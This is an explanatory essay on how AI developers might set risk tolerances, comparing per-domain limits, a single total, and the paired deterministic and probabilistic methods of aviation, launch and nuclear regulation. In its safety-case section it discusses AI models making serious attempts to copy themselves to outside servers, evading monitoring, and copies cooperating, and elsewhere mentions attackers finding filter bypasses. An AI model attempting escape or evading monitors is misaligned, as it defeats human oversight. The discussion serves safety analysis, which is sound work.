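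For the reply to hold, a developer would first have to work out the highest probability of harm that each limit allows. Meta's example criterion for biology allows a model under attack to give unsafe answers up to 60% of the time. The imagined developer estimates that there would be two serious attempts a year to make a weapon. If 60% of them got past the safeguards, and one in twenty of those ended in mass deaths, there would be 0.06 such events per year, compared with 0.0025 under a domain limit of 0.25%. To meet that limit, the developer would need evidence that no more than about one in 480 of the attempts that got past the safeguards would end in mass deaths.

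The real risk could be much lower or higher than this estimate, because the share of unsafe answers can differ from the share of attackers who succeed. An attacker can rephrase a question until the model answers it, but also needs many correct answers, the right materials and enough laboratory skill. Meta calls its percentages illustrative and says it may raise them. Still, without an estimate of this kind, nobody can tell whether a 40% refusal rate is strict.

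The developer would also have to show how sure it is that its safeguards work, because a low limit gives little protection if the developer can meet it with weak evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance.

Next, the highest risks allowed in each domain would have to add up to no more than the developer could accept overall. That total depends on the number of ways to cause harm as much as on the strictness of each limit. If a moderate rating from Meta allowed a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe through each of its twelve scenarios, the total could reach 1.2%. The developer would also need to leave room for harms outside its domains. Meta, for example, excludes harms that develop gradually and can still be remedied, and handles them through other processes.

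The limits would also have to stay fixed. Google DeepMind may judge the risk of a release partly by whether another company's public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This may be reasonable for one release, but it lets the acceptable level of risk rise when competitors are careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. Revisions can have a similar effect. Meta's 2026 version made it easier for a model to be rated high or critical, but also relaxed the measures that follow from those ratings. Without figures, an outsider cannot tell whether Meta now allows more or less total risk.

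A developer that could show all this would have chosen a total tolerance and divided it among its domains, which is called apportionment. It would not need to calculate a new total for every model. The biology team could keep testing refusals and the cyber team could keep testing intrusions, each against its own limit. But if the developer added a domain or relaxed a limit, it would have to keep the extra risk within the total by tightening another limit or using unallocated tolerance.

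## The case for one numerical limit on the total

A release exposes people to the risks from every domain at once. After the imagined developer releases its model, a woman in a large city could die from an engineered pathogen, from a chemical attack, or because a cyberattack has cut the power to her hospital. She cares about the chance that the release kills her by any route, and that chance can be too high even if every team stayed within its own limit.

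The main argument for a single numerical limit is that the people at risk bear the combined risk. A developer or regulator should therefore first decide how large that risk may be and then work out how much each domain may contribute. Someone who would object to a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe has no reason to object less because the company has divided it into four parts of 0.5% each.

Using one unit for all domains also helps a developer spend its safety budget well. Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds may unintentionally allow more risk in one domain than in another. If another million dollars would prevent 20 expected deaths a year in biology but only two in cybersecurity, a developer could see where to spend it from estimates in deaths, but not from a capability rating for each domain. They concede that estimates alone would bring this benefit, without any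 limit. They support adding a limit because it ties the estimate to a decision, and because a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

OpenAI has already written down part of such a limit. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its 2025 framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This description isn't specific to one domain, but OpenAI sets no maximum probability for it or for the other harms it describes.

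### What the AI proposals would limit

Several groups have proposed numerical risk limits for AI, but some of these limits don't cover every domain. Koessler and colleagues would set each risk threshold for a "type of risk", a group of scenarios with something in common. The group could cover all deaths caused by AI, or only deaths from biological attacks, so a developer could follow their advice without limiting the total. They do say a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, because it then accounts for a smaller part of the overall risk. A developer can apply that rule only if it has some idea of how much overall risk it would accept.

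Because AI risk estimates are still unreliable, they also want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to run extra tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto deployment. They also worry that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to ask separate assessors about separate steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

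*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which suggests a single limit on the total. But it also lets developers set a separate threshold for each domain, measured, for example, in economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones. Its sample tolerance, a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, covers only one kind of harm. A developer could adopt a tolerance like this in every domain without setting a limit on the total.

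The estimates in Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover all domains. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method that nuclear analysts and aerospace engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents step by step. In the AI version, assessors work through a list of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Jackson and colleagues note that this means looking for harm from a system's incompetence as well as its competence. The assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten, and a workbook combines the results in a report card.

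The report card estimates total risk but does not set a limit on it. Wisakanto and colleagues expect decision-makers to compare the estimate with acceptance criteria and other evidence. The bands are so wide that this comparison will settle only the easier cases. For example, four risks between 0.1% and 1% could add up to anywhere from 0.4% to 4%.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* contains the most direct call for a total. In this essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as their personal views, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say developers should estimate the total risk to society, including risks nobody has thought of, and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This limit covers all domains but varies with the benefits. It also avoids counting the same benefits once for each domain.

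Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left out the risk from highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that a developer may leave out a risk if it can show that it is below a stated percentage, but not because the risk is hard to understand. They expect an honest total to be too high to justify continued development. A developer that expects a low total has just as much reason to publish one, because the figure would be its best answer to their argument.

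### Assessing the parts and then the whole

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies one limit to a whole deployment. The developer must show that its AI systems have less than, say, a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period that the approval covers. The limit includes catastrophes caused by human misuse, AI systems acting on their own, or a combination of the two.

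The developer first lists specific outcomes that it must prevent, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. It then divides the deployment into subsystems, such as a single copy of the model and the software that monitors its output. One subsystem can add to the risk in several risk domains, because the domains are kinds of harm rather than parts of the product.

Next, the developer estimates the chance that at least one subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome without help from the others. If n subsystems each had the same independent probability p of doing so, the answer would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers react to failed attempts. In their example, the company withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them making a serious attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company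 catches one. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of these things happens, the probability of catastrophe is

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

Suppose 5% of attempts succeed and the company catches the other 95%. If it did nothing after catching an attempt, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. If it withdraws its systems after the first attempt it catches, the chance is 5%, however many attempts would have followed. If there is a 2% chance that any system makes a serious attempt during the window, the overall risk is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, which is equal to the limit. This calculation assumes the company notices every failed attempt. If 5% of attempts succeed, it catches 45% and the other 50% fail unnoticed, the chance of a success before the first catch rises from 5% to 10%. The systems might also learn from unnoticed failures, so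 Clymer and colleagues suggest giving them some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

The developer then considers subsystems acting together. If ten copies of the model attack at once, the developer can't use the first failure as a warning, and the chance of at least one success goes back up to 40%. Many copies might also pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none of them could design alone. Testing one copy would not reveal this, so Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how the quality of weapons research changes as the number of copies grows from ten to a thousand.

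Every subsystem can have an acceptably low risk by itself while the deployment's total risk exceeds the 0.1% limit, because there are many subsystems or because they cooperate. Clymer and colleagues treat combining the probabilities into an overall figure as optional, but a developer that skipped this step would struggle to show that it had met a numerical limit on the total.

### Precedents in aviation and spaceflight

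If US regulators apply their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to each catastrophic aircraft failure separately, the total risk depends on how many such failures are possible. An aircraft with 100 possible independent failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk of about one in ten million per flight-hour. A regulator could instead set a limit of one in ten million for the whole aircraft, assume 100 possible failures and divide the limit equally among them, which would allow each one in a billion.

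These shares would keep the total risk within the tolerance only if the count of possible failures was right. An aircraft with 300 possible failures could meet every separate limit and still have three times the intended total risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combines numerical limits with detailed rules for design, maintenance and operation, so passengers' safety doesn't depend on the arithmetic alone.

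The FAA, which also licenses rocket launches, used to set separate limits on the danger to the public from three hazards: debris, toxic gas and the pressure wave from a distant explosion. Each could cause no more than 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (FAA, 2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three hazards combined, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Because each hazard's risk is measured in expected casualties, analysts can add the three figures without knowing whether the hazards tend to occur together.

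The FAA also expresses the new limit to one significant figure, to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. A launch with a total risk of 149 × 10⁻⁶ therefore passes, because the total rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Under the three old limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, the highest total that could pass was 90 × 10⁻⁶, so the maximum rose by about two thirds. Koessler and colleagues say that the overall threshold stayed about the same, since the sum of the old limits is close to the new one, but that comparison leaves out the rounding.

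The launches in this table are invented, and the figures are in millionths of a casualty per launch.

| Launch | Debris | Toxic gas | Pressure wave | Total | Three limits of 30 | Combined limit of 100, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| B | 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 | Fails | Passes |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 | 140 | Fails | Passes |
| D | 100 | 40 | 20 | 160 | Fails | Fails |

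Launch B puts the public at less risk than launch A, but it fails the old rule because most of its risk comes from debris. No launch could pass the old rule and fail the new one, because the three old limits added up to less than the new total. In AI, the worry is that domain limits add up to more than anyone would accept as a total. The same could have happened with rockets if the old limits had been 60 each. A launch could then have passed all three with a total risk of 180, which is over the combined limit.

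The FAA could draw on the US Air Force's experience. The Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 before it decided in 2010 that a combined limit of 100 would not harm public safety. AI developers have no comparable record. The FAA's change is a good precedent for comparing a total with a limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate the total for an AI model.

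Even the FAA's total does not cover all the risk from a mission. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a text on space safety, distinguishes "accumulated" risk, which comes from one hazard over all phases of a mission, from "aggregated" risk, which comes from all hazards together. The FAA adds up the hazards but sets separate limits of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for launch and reentry, so a mission that includes both can have twice that risk. The company ACTA objected that neither limit covers a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed but said the law allows it to license only deliberate reentries. An AI developer could create similar problems by setting one tolerance for internal use and another for public release.

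As of August 2026, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still sets a combined limit on collective risk. The FAA judges case by case any hazard other than the three this limit covers. It also caps the risk to each member of the public at one in a million per launch. Without this individual cap, a company could meet the collective limit while placing nearly all the risk on a few people who live near the launch site.

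### Dividing a tolerance among AI domains

The imagined developer reserves 0.2 percentage points of its total tolerance of 1% per year for harms outside its four domains, which leaves 0.8% for the domains themselves. With the present safeguards, the teams estimate risks of 0.5% in biology, 0.2% in cyber, 0.1% in chemical weapons and 0.4% in loss of control. These add up to 1.2%, so the developer has to remove 0.4 percentage points before it can release the model. The table compares three ways of dividing the tolerance, using invented costs. No amount of money would reduce the biology risk below 0.2%.

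| | Estimated risk | Cost per 0.1-point reduction | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Cheapest shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.5% | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.33% | 0.2% |
| Cyberattack | 0.2% | $10 million | 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | $3 million | 0.2% | 0.27% | 0.3% |
| Reserve for other harms | | | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
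| Sum of shares | | | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of meeting the shares | | | $9 million | $15.7 million | $6 million |

Equal shares give the chemical team twice as much as it needs, while the loss-of-control team has to make a larger reduction. With proportional shares, every team cuts its risk by a third, including the two for which this is most expensive. The cheapest plan cuts biology risk by 0.3 points and loss-of-control risk by 0.1. A developer with only capability ratings could not find this plan.

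Each team must then turn its share into something it can test. Campos and colleagues propose using pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a set of laboratory tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of protection, such as the percentage of attacks that the filters stop. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level.

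For example, suppose the biology team still expects two serious attempts a year, and one in twenty attempts that got past the filters would cause mass deaths. To stay within 0.2%, the filters must stop 98% of attempts, since 2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.002. If a later model's score implied one in ten, the filters would have to stop 99%. If they could not, Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development until the filters reached 99%.

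The team could now explain why 98% was enough and 95% was not, but the explanation would depend on the "one in twenty" estimate, which no experiment has measured. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such figures from structured surveys of experts, based on test results where possible.

### Whether the shares are arbitrary

A 0.2% share for biology is partly arbitrary, like a limit that the biology team chose for itself, because many different divisions add up to 1%. But each of these divisions guarantees the same total, provided that the reserve is large enough, whereas the total is arbitrary too if the teams choose their limits separately. The choice of division affects who has to reduce their risk and what it costs, and the developer can give reasons for that choice, as it did with the cheapest shares.

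The objection is stronger when a share blocks a release that the total would allow. Under the cheapest shares, the biology risk might fall only to 0.25%, while cyber reaches 0.15%, chemical weapons 0.05% and loss of control 0.25%. Biology is over its share, but the four risks and the reserve add up to 0.9%, which is within the limit on the total. Launch B was in the same situation under the old rule. The developer could test only the total, as the FAA did, or let the cyber team transfer its unused 0.05% to biology.

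Transfers again let one team make room for another just by lowering its own estimate, a problem that supporters of separate limits raised. Koessler and colleagues' reason for setting limits in advance applies here too, because a company that has seen the results will be tempted to move the shares to fit them. The company could prevent this by allowing a transfer only after a measured improvement, such as filters that stop more attacks when testers repeat the same test, and not after a panel revises its guess. The loss-of-control team, which has the least evidence, could then receive a transfer but would seldom be able to make one.

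The reserve is the hardest share to justify, because no test can show that the risks nobody has listed add up to less than 0.2%. If they come to 1.5%, the developer exceeds its tolerance whatever its four teams do. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseeable risks. Collman and colleagues want the developer to put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess.

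Keeping the reserve fixed may also be a mistake. Collman and colleagues argue that a model's abilities tend to grow together, so a model that has crossed a known danger threshold may have crossed others that nobody has identified. If they are right, the developer should increase the reserve as its models become more capable. Raising it from 0.2% to 0.4%, for example, would leave 0.6% for the four teams, half the risk they estimate with the present safeguards.

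## The case for using both, as nuclear safety does

Nuclear engineers test a plant against one fault at a time and also add up the risk from all its faults, because a plant can pass either check and still be dangerous. They test individual faults with deterministic analysis, which shows whether the plant withstands a given initiating event, such as a pipe break or an earthquake, under fixed and pessimistic assumptions. They estimate the total risk with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), another name for the step-by-step method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI.

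### Testing one fault at a time

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its inspectors use its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) to help them judge safety cases. The principles set out how an operator should carry out a deterministic analysis.

The operator starts by listing the initiating events that could expose anyone to a significant dose of radiation. The list has to cover equipment failures, human errors, fires and floods inside the plant, and natural and man-made hazards outside it. It also has to cover periods when the reactor is shut down.

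The operator then selects the events that the design must withstand, which together make up the design basis. ONR lets it leave out plant faults that would happen less often than about once in 100,000 years. It can also leave out natural hazards, such as a flood of a certain height, that would happen less often than once in 10,000 years on a cautious estimate.

For each remaining event, the operator assumes that the reactor is in the worst condition its operating rules allow, and that any equipment staff may take out of service for maintenance is out of service. The operator also assumes that one more component fails in the systems that should deal with the event, which is known as the single failure criterion. The operator can count on action by staff only if they would have enough time and information, as well as suitable procedures and training.

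Finally, the operator calculates what would happen and compares the result with acceptance criteria. As far as is reasonably practicable, at least one physical barrier around the radioactive material must stay intact, no radioactivity may escape, and nobody may receive a significant dose. The operator must also show that a slightly worse event would not have far worse consequences.

Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which can replace the cooling water lost through a leaking pipe. The safety analysis assumes that one pump is out for maintenance and that a single failure disables another. If the third pump keeps the fuel cool enough, the plant passes for this event. The test doesn't depend on how often pumps fail, so a bad estimate of their reliability can't undermine the result.

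### What a pass leaves out

The third pump could fail too. The plant passes the test whether this would happen once in ten leaks or once in a million, because the test covers only one failure beyond the leak and its direct effects.

Rare faults can also add up. If 50 faults each happen once in 200,000 years on average, each is rare enough to leave out of the design basis, but one of them will happen every 4,000 years on average. ONR therefore expects operators to address excluded faults by other means, including PSA. Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues (2022) warn in *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches* that PSA can have a similar problem, because analysts who screen out many low-risk hazards one by one may remove a significant part of the total risk.

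The number of events in the design basis makes no difference to the result either. A plant with 20 events and a plant with 200 can both pass every test, although the second has many more ways to have an accident. ONR does forbid operators from exploiting this by dividing similar events into smaller groups to avoid having to protect against them. The imagined AI developer could have raised its permitted risk in a similar way, by splitting the cyber domain in two.

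### Adding up the accidents

A PSA starts from the same kind of initiating event but follows every combination of later successes and failures, usually in a diagram called an event tree. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and analysts calculate its frequency with the same multiplication the biology team used for its estimate.

Suppose the invented plant has a leak once in 100 years, or 10,000 times in a million years. The emergency pumps all fail in one leak out of 100. Staff can then start a set of backup pumps by hand, but in one case out of ten they are too late. If either set of pumps works, the plant still needs long-term cooling, which fails one time in 1,000.

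| Emergency pumps | Backup pumps | Long-term cooling | Frequency per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Works | 9,890.1 | Core intact |
| Work | Not needed | Fails | 9.9 | Core damage |
| Fail | Work | Works | 89.91 | Core intact |
| Fail | Work | Fails | 0.09 | Core damage |
| Fail | Fail | Not reached | 10 | Core damage |

The frequencies of the three sequences that damage the core add up to 19.99 per million years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Analysts do the same for every other initiating event, then add all the totals together to get the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

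The calculation picks up differences that the deterministic test misses. Suppose the staff, overwhelmed after losing the emergency pumps, failed to start the backup in half of cases instead of a tenth. The frequency of core damage from leaks would triple to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The deterministic result would not change, because the third emergency pump still works in that test.

Now suppose eight kinds of event each contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the plant's core damage frequency: small leaks, large pipe breaks, loss of outside power, fires, internal floods, earthquakes, storms and loss of river water. Each contribution is a fifth of Hungary's limit of 10⁻⁴ per year. Together they come to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one accident in 6,250 years, when the limit is one in 10,000. The plant could pass all its deterministic tests and still exceed the limit by 60%.

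### Why the total is not enough

Even if a PSA counts everything, deterministic tests can find a weakness that barely affects its result. Suppose analysts estimate that a fault happens once in 10,000 years and that the plant's only pump for dealing with it fails once in 100 times. The fault contributes 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency, which is 1% of the Hungarian criterion. But the plant fails the deterministic test, because the single failure that the test assumes would leave it with no pump.

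If the analysts are wrong and the fault happens once a century, its contribution is 10⁻⁴, which is all that the criterion allows. With a second, independent pump of the same quality, the contribution would be 10⁻⁶ even at this higher frequency. The deterministic test requires the operator to install protection that is sufficient even if the estimated frequency is a hundred times too low.

A supporter of a single total could reply that the second pump is a poor use of money if the estimate is right. It would prevent less than one accident in a million years, and the operator might save more lives by spending the money on fire protection. This objection is fair where engineers have good data, but the case for the second pump is stronger when the data is weak, because the operator can't know which spending saves more lives.

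In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR wants both kinds of evidence for the worst accidents, which release a very large amount of radioactivity or release it before people nearby can be protected. Unless such an accident is physically impossible, the operator should use deterministic and probabilistic methods together to show that it is extremely unlikely.

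### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, American design rules put great weight on one initiating event, the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first full PSA of commercial reactors. The study found that small breaks and transients contributed more to the chance of a core meltdown than the large break did. A transient is a disturbance in normal operation, such as an interruption in the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. These milder events happen much more often than a large break, and they can lead to a meltdown if several other things then go wrong.

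In March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped as it would through a small break in a pipe. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

One accident can't confirm the study's frequency estimates, but this one fit the study's ranking of causes. It combined an ordinary transient, a stuck valve and a human error, so an analysis that added only one equipment failure to each initiating event could easily have missed it.

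Analysts later added more hazards to the total. The IAEA describes a 1980 study of the Indian Point plant in New York State that combined faults inside the plant with fires, high winds and earthquakes to give one frequency for core melt.

### British and American criteria

In Great Britain, ONR's inspectors compare the results of a PSA with numerical levels. The 2026 draft gives two levels for each measure of risk. An operator should meet the basic safety level. Inspectors stop looking for improvements once the risk is below the regulatory focus level, which is much lower. The table shows some of these levels as annual frequencies, with doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose.

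| Measure of risk | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual from accidents, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Any single accident that gives a person on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| All accidents at one facility that give a person off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| All accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

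The second row applies to each accident separately, so ten accidents could each meet the basic level while their total was ten times that level. The last two rows are totals, one for a single facility and one for the whole site.

None of these figures is a legal limit. The law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, even when they are below the basic safety level. The basic safety level comes closest to a limit, since ONR calls the risk above it unacceptable. A plant above that level may keep running only if no practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors then expect a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise they consider shutting the plant down. The regulatory focus level is only a guide for inspectors, and ONR says nobody should treat it as a target.

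The 2014 principles also include a guideline that designers should use PSA to keep any class of accident from contributing disproportionately to the total, for example a tenth or more. In the invented plant, each of the eight contributors makes up an eighth of the total, so all of them would exceed this guideline.

The NRC combines the two approaches when an operator wants to change an existing plant. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, covers changes to the requirements and commitments under which a plant holds its licence. An operator might want to test a pump less often and use a PSA to argue that this would hardly increase the risk. Even if the calculated increase is small, the change must also preserve defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to a disaster. The NRC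 expanded its guidance on defence in depth in the guide's third revision, in 2018.

According to the IAEA, analysts who assess changes to a nuclear plant normally look at the total core damage frequency as well as the increase from each change. If they looked only at increases, an operator could make twenty changes that each added negligible risk and end up with a much more dangerous plant.

American regulators have also treated risk totals as guides. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that such totals had informed decisions for decades without being a formal requirement. The NRC was then drafting rules for advanced reactors that would have required applicants to propose an overall risk measure and show that they met it. The final rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Retires Old Guide for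 Nuclear Decommissioning Plans*.

### A worked total from Hungary

The IAEA describes how analysts added up the risks at Paks, a Hungarian power station with four reactors. The regulations limit core damage frequency to 10⁻⁴ per year, counting all initiating events and operating modes except sabotage.

The analysts divided each contributor into smaller parts before adding them up. For earthquakes, they calculated the frequency of core damage for each of seven ranges of ground motion in each operating state of the plant. The third-strongest range contributed 58% of the earthquake risk. The strongest contributed only 3%, because such earthquakes are rare, so an analysis of only the worst imaginable earthquake would have missed most of the risk.

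For most contributors, the analysts had a probability distribution showing how uncertain the estimate was, but for fires and internal floods they had only single figures. They combined the distributions by simulation, then shifted the result upwards by the sum of the single figures.

The table shows each contributor's share of the total. The IAEA gives a frequency of 7.06 × 10⁻⁶ per year for internal faults. The other frequencies can be calculated from this frequency and the shares if the same version of the model produced all the figures.

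| Contributor | Share of core damage frequency | Implied frequency per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 34.3% | 30 |
| Internal floods | 30.3% | 26 |
| Extreme weather and loss of river water | 23.8% | 21 |
| Internal faults (equipment failures and human errors) | 8.1% | 7 |
| Internal fires | 3.5% | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 87 |
| Hungarian criterion | | 100 |

No contributor reaches a third of the criterion, but together they come to 87% of it. Someone who looked only at internal faults would have estimated the plant's risk at 7% of the criterion.

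The flood figure is high because a reassessment found an unexpected weakness. A burst high-energy pipe could knock down a brick wall, and the falling wall could disable vital equipment. The plant's managers decided to strengthen the wall's supports. From the total, they could also see that even if this removed the whole flood contribution, a risk of about 61 per million years would remain.

The total is incomplete because the analysts had not yet calculated the risk from tornadoes, extreme air temperatures, or river contamination while a reactor was shut down. The total was only about 13 per million years below the criterion, so the missing risks could push it over. The IAEA's safety guidance allows an operator to leave out a hazard when checking compliance with an overall criterion only if the operator shows by other means that the missing risk does not threaten compliance.

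An annual total can also hide short periods of high risk. In one stage of restarting the reactor after a shutdown, the core damage frequency from internal faults is about 50 times higher than at full power. If the plant ran like this all year, the risk from internal faults alone would be three times the criterion. But the stage lasts only about four hours a year, so it adds less than 2% to the annual risk from internal faults. ONR does not let operators justify a period of unusually high risk by its short duration alone, and expects them to have safeguards for that period.

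The Paks nuclear plant uses its total risk to show that it meets the criterion. To find improvements, its engineers go back to the separate analysis of each hazard, then compare the benefit of each proposed change with the total risk.

### The same pairing for an AI model

The imagined AI developer could use both methods too. Its list of initiating events might include a serious attempt to build a biological weapon with the model's help, the theft of the model, the spread of a new way around its filters, a faulty update that disables a safeguard, and an attempt by the model to act without permission. The developer would include every event in the design basis unless it could show that the event was very rare.

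For each event, testers would assume that the attacker knows the best way around the safeguards that testers have found. They would give the model every tool a customer could give it, and assume that the team monitoring its use has the fewest staff company rules allow. They would then switch off each safeguard in turn and check whether the others still prevented serious harm. Developers already test their safeguards under attack, but this test would also show whether any domain depends on a single safeguard.

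Each team would also draw an event tree. The biology team had estimated that one serious attempt in twenty would get past the safeguards, and its tree would break this figure down by safeguard. If the filter misses one attempt in ten, and account monitoring misses half of those, one attempt in twenty gets past both. The team could then see that the risk would halve if account monitoring missed only a quarter of the attempts that beat the filter.

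Suppose all four domains pass the tests with one safeguard switched off. If their risks are still those the teams estimated before dividing the tolerance, the total with the reserve is 1.4%, which exceeds the 1% tolerance even though every domain passed. The developer then improves its safeguards until the total is within tolerance. But if the cyber team reduced its risk by replacing two safeguards with one excellent filter, the model might carry out a full attack on a company's network when testers switched the filter off. Cyber would then fail its test, and the developer would have to add another safeguard even though the total was within tolerance.

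The developer could also copy the British use of two levels. In ONR's table, the lower level is always a hundredth of the upper one, so an upper level of 1% would give a lower level of 0.01%. Above 1%, the developer would normally hold the model back. Between the two levels, it would have to make every practicable reduction in risk, and below 0.01% it could stop looking for more. A wide band between the levels is useful when estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

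ONR's guideline on balance would be harder to copy. With four domains, at least one must contribute a quarter or more of the total, so a one-tenth limit would make sense only for narrower classes, such as individual threat scenarios. ONR's rule about short periods would be easier to apply. Under it, a developer could not excuse a week without its biology filter on the grounds that the yearly average had barely changed.

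### Where reactors are a poor guide

Reactor engineers have a fairly settled list of things that can go wrong. Brinkman and colleagues mention more than 120 separate hazards that analysts can screen for a given site, before they consider combinations. The analysts at Paks knew that tornadoes were missing from their total. AI developers have no agreed list, and a new model may have abilities that make new accidents possible. If nobody has listed an event, analysts won't run a deterministic test or build an event tree for it, so using both methods does not protect against it.

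Attackers are another problem because they adapt. Unlike a leak in a pipe, a criminal's attack may well be timed for when a safeguard is down. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker who tries thousands of variations may find one that gets past both, use it again and post it online. Until the company closes the gap, nearly every attack that uses the method will succeed.

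The standard PSA calculation, as the IAEA describes it, treats initiating events as random and assumes that earlier events do not change the chance of later ones. That is reasonable for pipe breaks but not for attackers, who learn from each other's successes. The Hungarian criterion leaves out sabotage, and ONR covers security in a separate set of principles. Nuclear practice therefore offers the least help with deliberate misuse, which is the main concern in the biological, chemical and cyber domains. Assuming a single random failure is too mild when an intelligent opponent chooses what to attack. The developer could partly adjust for this by testing pairs of safeguards against one attack designed to beat both.

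Many serious nuclear accidents also share a stage, damage to the core, so analysts can add up core damage frequencies without predicting how many people each accident would kill. An engineered pathogen, a power cut and an escaped model have no such stage in common. The biology team could count how often a usable weapon design gets past the safeguards, and the cyber team could count successful intrusions, but adding the two counts would not give a meaningful total. For that, the developer has to estimate deaths or some other shared measure of harm in each domain, and the last steps leading to that harm are the hardest to estimate.

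Finally, AI developers have much less data on failures than nuclear operators do. Paks updates its PSA every year and reviews its component reliability data every ten years, using the plant's own records where possible. Where neither the plant nor the wider industry has data, ONR accepts expert judgement in a PSA if the operator justifies it and considers its effect on the results. An AI developer can test a filter thousands of times, so it may have good figures for the early branches of an event tree. For later branches, such as the chance that someone with a weapon design goes on to cause mass deaths, it must rely mostly on judgement. It may also replace the model within months, before it has learned much about how that model fails.

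Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. The IAEA describes a method in which analysts take real incidents at reactors, estimate how likely each was to end in core damage given what had already gone wrong, and add up the results. The sum is a useful index, though not an estimate of core damage frequency. An AI developer could keep a similar record of incidents, such as an update that disabled a filter for an afternoon, or an account that obtained half of a dangerous protocol before staff closed it. The developer would still have to judge how close each incident came to disaster, but it would be judging real events.

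## The case for an overall judgement without a total number

Developers have to judge, rather than measure, the last steps leading to mass deaths. Supporters of an overall judgement therefore conclude that a total number built on those steps is also a judgement, even though it looks like a measurement. They want a responsible person or body to weigh the risks from all domains against each other and against the benefits, and to give written reasons for the decision.

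Makers of medical devices already work this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also reached an overall judgement in both its February and August 2026 Risk Reports.

### Harms with no common unit

Governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. But releasing an AI system could also expose medical records, weaken trust in elections, or make it harder for people to correct AI systems later, and these harms have no agreed monetary value.

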